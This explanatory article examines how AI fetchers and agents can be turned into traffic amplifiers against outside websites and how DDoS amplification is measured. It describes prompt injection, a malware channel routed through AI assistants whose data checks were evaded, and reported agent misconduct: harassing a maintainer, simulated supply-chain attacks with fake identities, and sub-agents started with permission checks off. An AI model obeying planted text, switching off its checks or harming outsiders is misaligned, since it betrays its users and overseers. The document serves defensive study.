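Like Flesch's flaw, the others that researchers have published involve a fetcher that goes to any address a user gives it, but they don't involve a long list of addresses. In November 2025 SecurityWeek reported that Jacob Krut, a security engineer, had found one in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users can tailor. A custom GPT can connect to outside services at addresses its builder supplies, and OpenAI did not check those addresses properly. Krut used this to make OpenAI's servers query an internal service of the Azure cloud they ran on, and obtained an access token. The flaw put OpenAI at risk, not other websites.

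OpenAI handled that report very differently. It rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it quickly after Krut submitted it through the bug bounty programme, according to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*. Flesch had used the same programme ten months earlier without success. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and OpenAI may have improved its process in between. But self-interest would explain the difference, and it might also explain the uneven repairs that Pellegrino and colleagues saw.

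Flaws in The Librarian, an AI assistant that manages email, calendars and documents, put both its operator and outsiders at risk. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that coordinates the repair of software flaws, described them in a notice titled *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026). A logged-in user could use the assistant's web-fetching tool to scan the company's internal network, reach its administrative pages, and relay requests to outside addresses through the company's servers. The relaying has its own entry in the CVE catalogue of software flaws. The notice doesn't mention one request being turned into many. The company has since fixed the flaws and handed web retrieval to an outside provider.

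In February 2026, *AI in the Middle*, by the security company Check Point, showed that two much larger assistants would also fetch web pages for users without an account. In the test, a program posing as malware asked Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Microsoft Copilot to open a page on a website that the researchers had set up. The program hid information about its machine in the page's address, and the assistant's summary of the page contained a command for the program. Anyone watching the network would have seen only traffic between the machine and a well-known AI service. Check Point reported its findings to Microsoft and xAI.

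The experiment reproduced two of the conditions of Flesch's flaw a year later: the fetcher accepted addresses from strangers, and there was no account to suspend. Each prompt led to a visit to a single page, which makes the assistants reflectors. Check Point did not try to make either assistant open a long list of addresses on one site, so the test doesn't show whether they limit such requests.

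## What harm can attackers make AI agents do to outsiders?

The ChatGPT function that Flesch found could only request pages. Anyone who controls an AI agent can do much more to a website. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, notes that an agent in a browser can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Many agents can also send email.

Researchers have shown in tests that strangers can redirect agents, and agents have bothered outsiders in practice without an attacker. The full attack, in which someone turns other people's agents against an outside target, is so far an inference from these findings.

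### Dishonest users and planted instructions

The simplest way to misuse an agent is to open an account and ask the agent to do the harm. The model may refuse, and the operator can suspend the account. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports refusal rates from two tests, both run without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. In the first, the model received 61 malicious requests ten times each, including requests for denial-of-service code, and refused 90.3% of the time. In the second, it operated a computer and refused about 86% of 112 harmful tasks, some of which involved large-scale abuse.

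Those requests were recognisably harmful, but a request that contributes to a flood of traffic may not look harmful. Opening a hundred pages of a shop to compare prices is an ordinary job for an agent, and the wording of the request doesn't show whether a thousand other accounts have just asked for the same pages. High refusal rates therefore protect better against users who want attack software than against users who want a great many normal visits.

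A user can also lie about owning the target. The same model helped with 98.4% of a set of sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing websites for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also found that the model was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify.

Attackers can also use indirect prompt injection, which doesn't require an account with the AI company. The attacker only has to plant text where honest users' agents will read it, and can email the same text to a thousand inboxes. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the content it reads as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from content. In Anthropic's example, an email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks an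 agent to summarise the inbox, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had wanted that.

An agent that obeys such a text is another confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone else's purpose. In the standard example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills without checking whether the user had the right to use its permission.

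A redirected agent makes the same mistake with its user's authority. It may be logged in to the user's accounts and able to send email from the user's address, and it may connect to websites from network addresses those sites trust. If text planted by an attacker makes the agent send a complaint, the complaint comes from a real person's account. The target can't block that person as a spammer without also blocking their genuine messages.

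The planted texts that Zscaler found on live websites were meant to extract payments from the agents' own users, and most research on injection also concerns harm to the user. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted instructions could make agents leak their users' data through web search tools, and found that well-known attack patterns still succeeded. To steal data this way, an attacker has to make the agent contact a destination that its user never chose. An attack on a third party requires the same step, so the result is relevant here.

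### How often planted instructions work

In Anthropic's first tests of its Chrome browser agent, in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time, the software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time. The tests covered 123 cases, with the agent working autonomously and without mitigations. The rates in the September 2026 system card are much lower. In the tests behind those rates, Anthropic planted an instruction in each of 110 environments, where the agent was certain to encounter it, and ran each environment ten times. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the instruction.

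| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments with a success | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Auto mode combines two safeguards, one that checks incoming content for text that looks like a planted instruction and another that blocks potentially dangerous actions before the agent takes them. The column without safeguards shows results for the model alone. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always has the first safeguard on.

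The average of 2.64% represents 29 successes in 1,100 attempts, all of them in ten environments. The planted text worked in 29 of 100 attempts in those ten, and never in the other hundred environments. An attacker could test several texts in advance and publish only the one that worked, which might succeed on roughly three visits in ten against an unprotected agent.

The zeros for auto mode are encouraging, but the test was limited. Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't designed to defeat auto mode. The test also used only 110 texts. If 2.7% of all such texts could get past auto mode, a sample of that size would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of containing none of them.

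The security company Gray Swan tested tailored attacks on coding agents by training an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and allowing it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and a stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 56.87%. Screening the incoming text reduced the stronger version's success rate to 12.80%. Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real conditions, which seems fair, since few attackers can rehearse against the exact situation they will meet.

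The stronger attacker succeeded only against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a filter flags a security request as dangerous. Older models also accounted for 21 of the 29 successes in the browser test. The newest model in a product is therefore a poor guide to how well the product resists injection.

Comparable figures for other companies' browser agents are scarce. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the large laboratories' publications and found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one and Google for none. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

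The best comparison between companies is a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic reports. It contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. These rates show that resistance varies widely between agents, but they overstate the risk of a single visit, because a visiting agent will usually encounter a planted text only once. Fable 5.1's rate for one attempt was 0.1%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

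None of these rates quite fits an attack on a third party. Gray Swan's scenarios involve serious and irreversible actions such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. An instruction to open five pages on an unrelated website looks much less alarming, both to the model and to a filter that searches for dangerous actions, so agents might follow it more often. In the browser test, Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios, which is weak evidence for this. But an action that is mild for the user can still be severe for the target, who receives the combined actions of every agent that complied.

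### Page loads and searches

Unlike the WordPress floods, a flood of page requests from AI agents is only argued so far.

An agent's visit can put more load on the target's server than a simple fetcher's. An agent that uses a full browser may load a page's images and scripts as well as its text. It can also type unusual phrases into the site's search box, and the server usually can't answer those searches from a stored copy.

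Agents are slow, however, because the model has to process each page before choosing the next step. If each agent takes five seconds per step and makes one request each time, an attacker would need 50,000 agents working at once to match the 10,000 requests per second of the 2016 WordPress attack. A small site with a slow search function is a more realistic target, since 100 agents would be enough to overload one that fails at 20 searches per second.

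### Emails, forms and bug reports

People are much easier to overload than servers. A web server can handle 2,000 page loads in seconds or minutes. If agents instead filed 2,000 bug reports, and a volunteer spent five minutes on each, the reports would take about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. They needn't be false or malicious, as long as somebody has to read them to find out they are useless.

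Several incidents show that agents can reach people this way. In December 2025, agents in a public experiment sent well-known programmers thank-you emails that nobody had asked for. In February 2026, an agent published a post attacking a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The OpenAI agents that made thousands of edits to a German wiki are another example. In each case the agents had working accounts, and the websites and mail systems let their messages through. No attacker is known to have directed any of these agents.

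Laboratory tests have gone further than these incidents. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent evaluations, reported in OpenAI's system card, in which the model attempted simulated supply chain attacks. Such attacks insert harmful code into software that other programs rely on. The model also created fake identities. A maintainer can block one account that sends a hundred useless reports, but a hundred invented people would be harder to stop. The simulations show what a model may do in pursuit of a task, but not that text planted on a web page could set off such a campaign.

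### Exploits and relayed traffic

A single request can do damage if it contains an attack, such as the kind Zalewski imitated in his test of search crawlers. An agent can reach weaknesses that a crawler would miss, because it can submit forms and try something else after an error. But a model may recognise an attack string and refuse to send it, while a crawler follows any link it accepts.

The greater danger probably comes from the agent's access to the user's login. Suppose the administrator of an online shop asks an agent to read customer reviews, and one review contains an instruction to change the shop's settings. If the agent follows it while logged in as the administrator, the shop's software will accept the change as authorised, even if the software has no flaws. The harm then falls on outsiders, in this case the shop's customers. Injection tests have demonstrated each step, but using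 them against outsiders in this way remains hypothetical.

Attackers may also want an assistant only to hide malware's communications, as in Check Point Research's experiment with Grok and Microsoft Copilot. Malware has long done this through services such as Gmail, Dropbox and Notion, but the company that runs the service can close the account or cancel the access key. The two assistants could be used without an account or a key. They had some restrictions, such as refusing to open unencrypted websites or bare IP addresses. Some checks also blocked obviously sensitive data, but the researchers got past those checks by disguising the data.

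Check Point says the demonstration took place in a controlled research setting, so it is not evidence that criminals use the method. In a real attack, the victim would be the owner of the infected machine. An attacker could also stay hidden by having an assistant examine a target's website. This would use the same ability to open an address and report what is there, but the experiment didn't test it.

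### When one instruction sets off many steps

A single instruction to an agent can lead to many actions even without a long list of addresses. A lead agent may divide a task among sub-agents, which are copies of a model that each work on one part. If it starts ten sub-agents and each opens 20 pages, the fan-out is 200 requests. If every page fails twice before it loads, retries raise the number of requests the target receives to 600, and the failures may be a sign that its server is struggling. An agent can also enter a loop, for example when every page it opens links to another that seems relevant.

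Limits on a lead agent don't help much if they don't also apply to its sub-agents. During internal use of its new model, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model had started sub-agents with permission checks switched off. These cases and other ways of working around safeguards together made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish its user's task, but the cases show that a restriction on one agent may not apply to the sub-agents it starts.

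Several studies have measured how far a malicious tool can multiply an agent's work. A tool here is an outside service that the agent calls, such as a document library. In *Persistent Billable State*, the attacker controls the answers of a tool that the agent's operator has already approved, and the attack runs as follows:

1. An honest user's task leads the agent to call the tool.
2. The tool returns a long page and a suggestion to fetch the next one.
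3. The agent's software adds the page to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
4. The model requests the next page, and the cycle repeats.

The operator pays for the same text again on every cycle. If the first prompt contains *P* tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), each tool answer adds *T* tokens, and the agent calls the model *N* times, the total input is *N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*. With a first prompt of 1,000 tokens, answers of 5,000 tokens and 20 model calls, the total is 970,000 tokens, or 970 times the first prompt. The highest ratio in the study's 243 runs was 14,293.

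Those numbers are much larger than the amplification factors of DNS servers, but the two measure different things. In the example, the agent makes 20 model calls and only 19 tool requests. The number of requests grows in proportion to the number of cycles, while the bill grows roughly with the square of that number. All 19 requests go to the service that the attacker controls, so none reach an outside website.

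The other studies it cites also count tokens. *Beyond Max Tokens* reports up to 658 times the normal output, and a study of tools that call one another in circles reports up to 142 times. A test of a malicious add-on in a more realistic deployment found only six to seven times the normal number. None of these figures measures how many requests an outside target would receive.

For the attack to burden a third party, the repeated step would have to contact the target instead of the attacker's own server. The target would also have to do new work each time, which it wouldn't if the agent's software kept a copy of the page. The agent would have to continue after the target slowed down or returned errors, and the operator's limits would have to allow that. The first condition may be the easiest to meet. LeechHijack, a study that *Persistent Billable State* also cites, examined tools whose answers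 give an agent unauthorised work in addition to the user's task. That work could in principle include visits to a website.

A runaway agent costs its operator money, unlike a WordPress blog that sends an extra request every few minutes, so a limit that the operator sets to control its own bill may also stop an attack on someone else. In the study's replays, a combination of four limits, including one on total spending, stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But of 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect agents to tools, only 17 had any of the four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost.

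A spending limit also puts only a loose cap on the traffic an agent can send to a target. If each page visit costs the operator one cent, an agent with a one-dollar budget can still visit the same site 100 times.

### The expected number of actions

A simple formula estimates what a planted text would do to a target:

expected actions = agent visits × share that comply × actions each

Suppose that 20,000 agents read a page with a planted instruction, 2% of them follow it, and each of those takes five actions against the target. The target then receives 20,000 × 2% × 5 = 2,000 actions. These inputs are invented, although 2% is close to the rate for unprotected Claude agents in Anthropic's browser test. The table shows how the result changes with two common safeguards, and with an instruction that works as often as those in the ten vulnerable environments.

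| Situation | Calculation | Expected actions |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20,000 × 2% × 5 | 2,000 |
| The operator allows one such action per visit | 20,000 × 2% × 1 | 400 |
| Users must confirm, and approve 10% of actions | 20,000 × 2% × 5 × 10% | 200 |
| Both safeguards | 20,000 × 2% × 1 × 10% | 40 |
| No safeguards, and a text that works on 29% of visits | 20,000 × 29% × 5 | 29,000 |

A confirmation step stops only the actions that users notice and reject. If they approve 90% of actions out of habit, 1,800 of the 2,000 still go through. A cap on the number of actions per agent doesn't depend on users' attention, but it helps only if it is lower than the number the attacker wants from each agent. A cap of ten would change nothing in this example. Even with a cap of one, the target would still receive one action from every agent that complies.

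The expected number is an average, and the real number could be very different. Many agents run on the same model, so a text that works on one is likely to work on others, while a text that the model recognises as an attack may fail on nearly all of them. The total also doesn't account for timing. Over a month, 2,000 actions come to fewer than three an hour, which is too few to affect a web server, but 2,000 emails to one person would be about 67 a day.

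The attacker's effort depends on how the text reaches the agents. If it is on a popular page, the attacker writes it once and 20,000 agents may come across it. If the attacker has to email it to 20,000 inboxes, the agents take an average of one action against the target for every ten emails. The attacker could have sent all 20,000 emails directly to the target, so using the agents helps only if the borrowed identities make up for the lower volume.

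## How is the strength of an amplifier measured?

Published amplification factors differ enormously. An ordinary DNS reply has a factor of eight or nine, while a link preview on Mastodon reached 36,704. Some of the difference is real, but much of it depends on what people count and where they count it. Bytes, the usual unit, suit a flood that fills a network connection but work badly for web requests, which can exhaust a server while moving very little data.

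### Bytes and packets

Rossow, in *Amplification Hell* (2014), defined two factors that later studies still use:

bandwidth amplification factor = payload bytes from amplifier to target ÷ payload bytes from attacker to amplifier

packet amplification factor = packets from amplifier to target ÷ packets from attacker to amplifier

The payload is a packet's content without the headers that carry it across the network. Rossow left the headers out so that the figures would stay valid if the underlying protocols changed. The packet factor matters because routers and firewalls do some work for every packet, however small.

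Rossow measured 14 protocols that run over UDP. They included DNS, the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks, and the protocols of file-sharing networks, game servers and three botnets. The work had two stages:

1. Finding the servers. For most network services, Rossow sent requests to a million random addresses out of 2.6 billion and scaled up the result. In file-sharing networks and botnets, a program asked each known member for its neighbours, then asked those, and stopped after an hour. Game servers came from the lists that players use to find them.
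2. Measuring the replies. Rossow studied each protocol for the request with the largest reply, sent it to the servers found, and averaged the results.

| Protocol | Servers found | Byte factor, average | Byte factor, most powerful tenth | Packet factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS, open resolvers | 7,782,000 | 28.7 | 64.1 | 1.32 |
| DNS, authoritative servers | 255,819 | 54.6 | 98.3 | 2.08 |
| NTP | 1,451,000 | 556.9 | 4,670.0 | 3.84 |
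| SSDP (finds devices on a network) | 3,704,000 | 30.8 | 75.9 | 9.92 |
| SNMP v2 (monitors devices) | 4,832,000 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Quake 3 game servers | 1,059 | 63.9 | 82.8 | 1.01 |
| BitTorrent | 5,066,635 | 3.8 | 10.3 | 1.58 |

The column for the most powerful tenth is there because an attacker can test servers in advance and use only the best ones.

CISA adopted these averages in its alert, which lists DNS as "28 to 54". The two numbers are averages for different kinds of server, not a margin of error. The lower one is for open resolvers, which look up any name for anyone, and the higher one is for authoritative servers, which hold the records for particular names. The higher average covers only 1,404 authoritative servers that sign their answers, and signing makes the answers longer.

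NTP's factor is so high because a diagnostic command makes a server list its recent clients. An eight-byte request can trigger 100 packets of 440 bytes each, 5,500 times as much data. Most servers have fewer clients to list, so the average is much lower.

### Which values later work revised

The amplification figure for NTP changed most. *Taming the 800 Pound Gorilla* (Czyz, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2014) analysed weekly scans of the whole IPv4 internet and found that a typical NTP server amplified traffic only about fourfold.

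They counted every byte on the wire, including headers and the gaps between packets, so the smallest possible request takes up 84 bytes instead of eight. That alone would reduce Rossow's average to about 60. The rest of the difference comes from a few servers with enormous replies. One server in twenty returned about 90 kilobytes or more, and a handful of "mega amplifiers" returned gigabytes. Rossow's average probably comes from about 560 NTP servers, since each one in the sample stood for 2,600 on the internet, so a few long lists could raise it a great deal. An attacker can use the average to estimate what all the servers together would deliver, while the typical value describes a server picked at random.

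Cloudflare's *Understanding and mitigating NTP-based DDoS attacks* describes a reply that can be used to compare the counting rules. A 234-byte request drew ten packets totalling 4,460 bytes, a factor of 19. If each packet carried 42 bytes of headers, and the server would have answered the eight-byte request in the same way, the factor for the same reply is 505 under Rossow's rule and 56 under the on-wire rule.

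For DNS, the amplification factor depends heavily on the query. *Open DNS resolvers, from bad to worse* (APNIC, 2022) reports factors from 1.9 for a plain address lookup to 153.7 for a query designed to draw a 12-kilobyte answer. *Forward to Hell?* (Koch, Dolzmann and colleagues, 2025) puts the achievable range at 40 to 60 and cites earlier work in which the factor passed 80 while a domain was changing its signing keys.

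In *Grey Rhino Warning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked servers on the newer IPv6 network for longer lists, which raised the amplification factor of SNMP v2 from 6.3 to 115. They reported only some effective amplifiers, so their averages probably overstate what an ordinary server would do. Their NTP average of 665 is close to Rossow's, although they counted some of the headers.

Rossow excluded protocols that run over TCP because TCP's opening exchange makes forged addresses hard to use. *Exit from Hell?* later identified millions of systems that amplify TCP traffic by a factor of up to 20. CISA has also added protocols to its list, including Memcached, a system for storing data temporarily, which has an amplification factor of 10,000 to 51,000.

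### Number, capacity and timing

A factor is only a ratio. How much traffic reaches the target also depends on how much the attacker sends and how much the reflectors can carry:

traffic at the target = the smaller of (attacker's traffic × factor) and (number of reflectors × capacity of each)

Suppose an attacker sends 10 megabits per second to NTP servers with an amplification factor of 557. At that factor, the servers would send out about 5.6 gigabits per second. But if there are only 100 servers and each can send 20 megabits per second, the total cannot exceed 2 gigabits per second. A higher factor would not increase the traffic, because the limit depends on the number of servers and the speed of their connections.

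Quake 3 servers have more than twice the average amplification factor of open DNS resolvers, but Rossow found only 1,059 of them, compared with nearly eight million resolvers. But an attacker doesn't need millions of reflectors. Koch and colleagues note that most DNS attacks use between 10 and 1,000, and about 1.7 million open DNS devices remained in 2024. These devices vary so much in power that, according to APNIC, fixing the most powerful fifth would remove about 80% of the potential attack traffic.

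Koch and colleagues also showed that capacity affects an amplifier's strength. Many home and office routers pass DNS questions to a larger server and carry the long answers back. Some misconfigured devices pass on the question with the forged address, so the large server sends its answer straight to the target and the small device handles only the question. In the tests, such devices could cause more than 14 times as much traffic at the target as ordinary forwarding devices.

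Timing matters because a server fails at the peak of an attack. If an attacker sends questions for ten seconds and all the answers arrive within one, the peak is ten times as high with no extra data. Mastodon's random delay has the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues include timing in a broader formula:

amplification factor = number of amplifiers × packet factor × size factor × time factor

The size factor compares the sizes of reply and request packets, and the time factor is the time spent sending requests divided by the time in which the replies arrive. Multiplying by the number of amplifiers is questionable, because the attacker must send a request to each one. Ten times as many amplifiers means ten times as much request and reply traffic, so the ratio stays the same. In their measurements, Hu and colleagues set the number of amplifiers to one and left out the time factor.

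### When bytes are the wrong unit

A web server can fail long before its connection is full. If each search on a site takes 0.2 seconds of processor time, a server with four processor cores can complete at most 20 searches per second. If each results page is 50 kilobytes, the server sends 8 megabits per second at that rate, less than 1% of a one-gigabit connection.

Some pages take far more computing resources to serve than others. According to Wikimedia figures cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), bots account for about 35% of page views on Wikimedia's sites but more than 65% of the most resource-intensive requests. Bots request rarely read pages that Wikimedia's regional caches often have no copy of, so its main data centres have to serve them.

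An attack can also use up a server's connections. In *CDN Tsunami*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) set up a web server that accepted 256 connections at once. Four connections from their machine were enough to open 384 to the server through most of the content delivery networks they tested. Some ordinary visitors then waited up to 90 seconds and got an error message. The attack needed very little data, so a byte factor would make it look harmless.

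Two other factors describe such attacks better:

request factor = requests that reach the target ÷ requests the attacker sends to the service

work factor = work the target does ÷ work the attacker does

Work can mean seconds of processor time, seconds of database time or the seconds a connection stays open, as long as both numbers in the division use the same unit.

The request factor resembles fan-out but counts only requests that reach one target. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which one question to an AI search service triggered 10 to 40 fetches. If each fetch goes to a different site, the fan-out is at most 40 and the request factor for any one site is 1.

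DNS researchers already use similar measures. *DaLens* (Xu, Cai and colleagues) counts how many queries a DNS resolver sends for each request it receives. More than 10% of the amplifiers tested sent over 100 queries per request, and some sent close to 1,000. *NXNSAttack* (2020) divides the load on the victim by the load on the attacker, and includes the packets the victim sends as well as those it receives. This is a step towards a work factor, since answering a request also takes work.

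The work factor is hard to measure reliably for short messages. An attacker spends almost no processor time on a short message, so the ratio is huge, and a small error in measuring that time changes the ratio greatly. For someone defending a site, the processor time the target spends on each message is probably more useful.

### Measuring on one's own server

Anyone with a website can measure an AI service's request factor without sending traffic to anyone else's site. Chen and colleagues did this in autumn 2026 with the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They set up two websites, asked each service about a page there, and counted the requests in the server logs. Every question used a new page with a tag in its address that identified the service, so they could attribute the traffic even when xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser. They ran most tests at least three times.

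| What the website did | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the page normally (median requests) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Reported a temporary server error (requests) | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Redirected endlessly (redirects followed) | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

The request factor therefore depends partly on the target. A website that starts returning errors under load could receive several times as many requests from OpenAI's fetcher as a healthy one. No service waited when the website's response specified a ten-second delay before retrying.

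Each question needs a new page because all three services keep copies of pages. OpenAI reused its copy for about 30 minutes, and the other two reused theirs for up to a day or more. A tester who asks twice about the same page might record a request factor of zero the second time.

A researcher can test a function that accepts several links, as ChatGPT's did before OpenAI disabled it, by submitting one, two, five and then ten links to their own site, within the service's rules. If the number of requests rises in proportion to the number of links, the function probably opens every link. Small tests cannot show the maximum number of requests, and a large test also burdens the service.

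The owner can measure the work without any AI service by copying the site to a separate machine, requesting each type of page slowly, and recording the processor and database time. Multiplying that time by the request factor gives the processor and database time that one message uses. Anyone who wants to see a server fail under load should limit the speed of the test. Lin and colleagues capped their target at 100 megabits per second and the attacking machine at 30.

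### An illustration with 5,000 addresses

In a hypothetical example, an attacker sends a fetcher one message with 5,000 addresses on the same website. At 40 bytes per address, the message is 200 kilobytes. If each address returns a 100-kilobyte page, the target sends 500 megabytes. The byte factor is 500 megabytes ÷ 200 kilobytes = 2,500, and the request factor is 5,000. If the target needs 0.1 seconds of processor time to build each page, the message uses 500 seconds of the target's processor time.

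| Situation | Request factor | Data the target sends | Byte factor | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 5,000 | 500 MB | 2,500 | 500 s |
| The target already has finished copies of the pages | 5,000 | 500 MB | 2,500 | Very little |
| The service recognises that all the addresses lead to one page | 1 | 100 kB | 0.5 | 0.1 s |
| The fetcher disconnects after 10 kB of each page | 5,000 | 50 MB | 250 | 500 s |
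| The service makes at most ten fetches per site | 10 | 1 MB | 5 | 1 s |

Early disconnection reduces the byte factor by 90% but saves no processor time, because the target has already built the page when it starts sending. Serving stored copies of finished pages saves the target processor time but does not reduce the number of bytes it sends. The service's own cache removes nearly all the load on the target if the addresses lead to one page it can recognise, but has no effect if they lead to 5,000 different pages.

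The last row depends on whether the cap applies to each message or to each destination. If it applies to each message, the attacker can send ten addresses at a time. A 400-byte message then makes the target send one megabyte, so the byte factor returns to 2,500 (somewhat less in practice, because headers make up much of such a short message). The request factor stays at 10, so the attacker needs 500 messages to cause the original 5,000 requests. If the cap applies to each destination, further messages from any user cause no more requests to that destination until the limit resets.

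The figure of 2,500, like the Mastodon ratio, is based on data that the target sends, so it isn't comparable with Rossow's factors. If each of the 5,000 requests is 500 bytes long, the target receives 2.5 megabytes, and the factor for incoming data is only 12.5.

### Factors for content delivery networks

A content delivery network (CDN), such as Cloudflare's, stores copies of a website's pages and answers visitors on the website's behalf. An attacker can use a CDN as an amplifier by sending requests that the CDN has to pass on to the website.

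Lin and colleagues exploited a difference between two versions of HTTP, the protocol for web requests. HTTP/3 lets a visitor replace repeated header text, such as cookies, with short reference numbers. The six CDNs they tested accept HTTP/3 from visitors but contact websites in the older HTTP/1.1, which requires the full text, so a small request becomes a large one. With a standard list of headers, the amplification factor was between 36 and 66. On the three CDNs that let visitors add their own headers to the list, it reached about 350. An attacking machine that used less than 500 kilobits per second could fill the test site's 100-megabit connection. The factor stopped rising beyond 64 simultaneous requests on one connection, apparently because the CDN's processors could not expand the headers any faster.

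Earlier CDN studies, which Lin and colleagues summarise, obtained factors of about 44 and 166 with HTTP/2. A method based on requests for parts of files reached 43,000, and one based on image processing passed 100,000. These are far higher than NTP's 556.9, but a single ranking would mix incompatible quantities:

| Factor | What it counts | Type of figure | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556.9, NTP (Rossow) | Payload the target receives | Average | Forged sender's address |
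| About 4, NTP (Czyz and colleagues) | All bytes on the wire | Typical server | Forged sender's address |
| Over 100, DNS (Xu and colleagues) | Queries | Exceeded by a tenth of amplifiers | Specially prepared DNS records |
| About 350, CDN (Lin and colleagues) | Traffic the target receives | Highest measured | HTTP/3 and a CDN that stores visitors' headers |
| 43,000, CDN (earlier work) | Bytes | Highest reported | Large files on the target's site |

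The two NTP rows describe the same command on the same kind of server, but their figures differ more than a hundredfold. A table of attacks on AI agents would also include tokens as a unit.

The conditions an attack needs can matter more than its amplification factor. The method that reached 43,000 fails if the website has no large files, and the one that passed 100,000 needs large images and a CDN feature that the site's owner must have switched on. The HTTP/3 method needs nothing special from the website, and two of the six CDNs, Cloudflare and CloudFront, enable HTTP/3 by default. Lin and colleagues counted 42,330 potentially vulnerable subdomains among the million most popular domains, based on each subdomain's CDN and HTTP/3 support, without attacking any. Only 922 were on the three CDNs where the factor can reach 350, and two of those CDNs, Baidu and Tencent, have since deployed countermeasures.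 For the other 41,408 subdomains, the highest factor was between 36 and 51.

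## How often does this abuse happen, and how would anyone know?

There is no publicly known, confirmed case of an attacker overloading an outside website through an AI service. Such attacks may be rare or may go unnoticed. It is hard to tell which, because nobody seems to have published a systematic search for them. Even for DNS and time-server attacks, which researchers have tracked for more than a decade, counts still differ widely.

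### How researchers count forged-sender attacks

One common way to measure this abuse is to run a honeypot, a decoy server that answers requests as an open DNS or time server would. Attackers who scan the internet for reflectors find it and add it to their lists. When an attacker later sends it requests with a forged sender address, that address identifies the target but not the attacker. The honeypot stops answering after a few packets, so it adds almost nothing to the attack.

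*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of police action against booters, shows how much attack counts can vary. It covers the two years to June 2023 and draws on 4.6 million attack records from one honeypot network and 9.8 million from another.

Researchers can also look for attacks at an internet exchange point, where networks hand traffic to one another. *The Far Side of DNS Amplification* (Nawrocki, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) examined one packet in 16,000 at a European exchange during three months of 2019. A large honeypot network had missed 96% of the DNS attacks found there, or about 24,000. The honeypots recorded about 31,000 DNS attacks in the same months, nearly all of which were missing from the exchange's data.

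Companies that sell protection against attacks can detect an attack on a customer no matter which reflectors the attacker used. But they know little about attacks on anyone else, and they rarely share their records.

### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how projects define a single attack. *SoK* (Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues, 2023) applied the rules of several honeypot projects to the same three months of recordings. One project counts an attack whenever a single decoy receives five packets with no gap longer than 15 minutes. Another counts packets across all its decoys and requires 100, with no gap longer than ten minutes. The looser rule produced 30.3 million attack records and the stricter one 4.4 million. The number of distinct targets differed by only 15%, so it is much safer to compare.

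A larger problem is that honeypots miss most attacks. Nawrocki and colleagues compared honeypot records with those of a protection company that had about 22% of the market. The honeypots had recorded 11% of the company's NTP attacks and 4% of its attacks through LDAP, a directory protocol. Counting even a single packet as an attack barely raised these shares, because the honeypots had received no traffic relating to most of the targets. Earlier researchers had concluded that they were recording nearly everything, because they had added honeypots until new ones revealed hardly any new targets. One team put its coverage at 85% to 97%.

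Attackers work from lists of amplifiers, and if a list contains none of a project's decoys, adding more decoys of the same kind may not help. Decoys also limit their replies, which makes them unattractive to attackers. Even when an attacker does use a decoy, the project can fail to count the attack. For example, sending a target one gigabit per second for five minutes takes 37.5 gigabytes of traffic. With 13-byte requests and an amplification factor of 557, the attacker needs about 5.2 million requests. If these are spread over 2.3 million NTP servers, each server receives about two, too few to count as an attack under any of the projects' rules. Attacks spread this widely are probably rare, since most attackers use far fewer reflectors.

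Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *The Age of DDoScovery*, combining ten data sets from universities and companies that covered 2019 to mid-2023. They counted 28.5 million targets, where a target is one address on one day. Only 0.55% of them appeared in the data of all four academic observatories.

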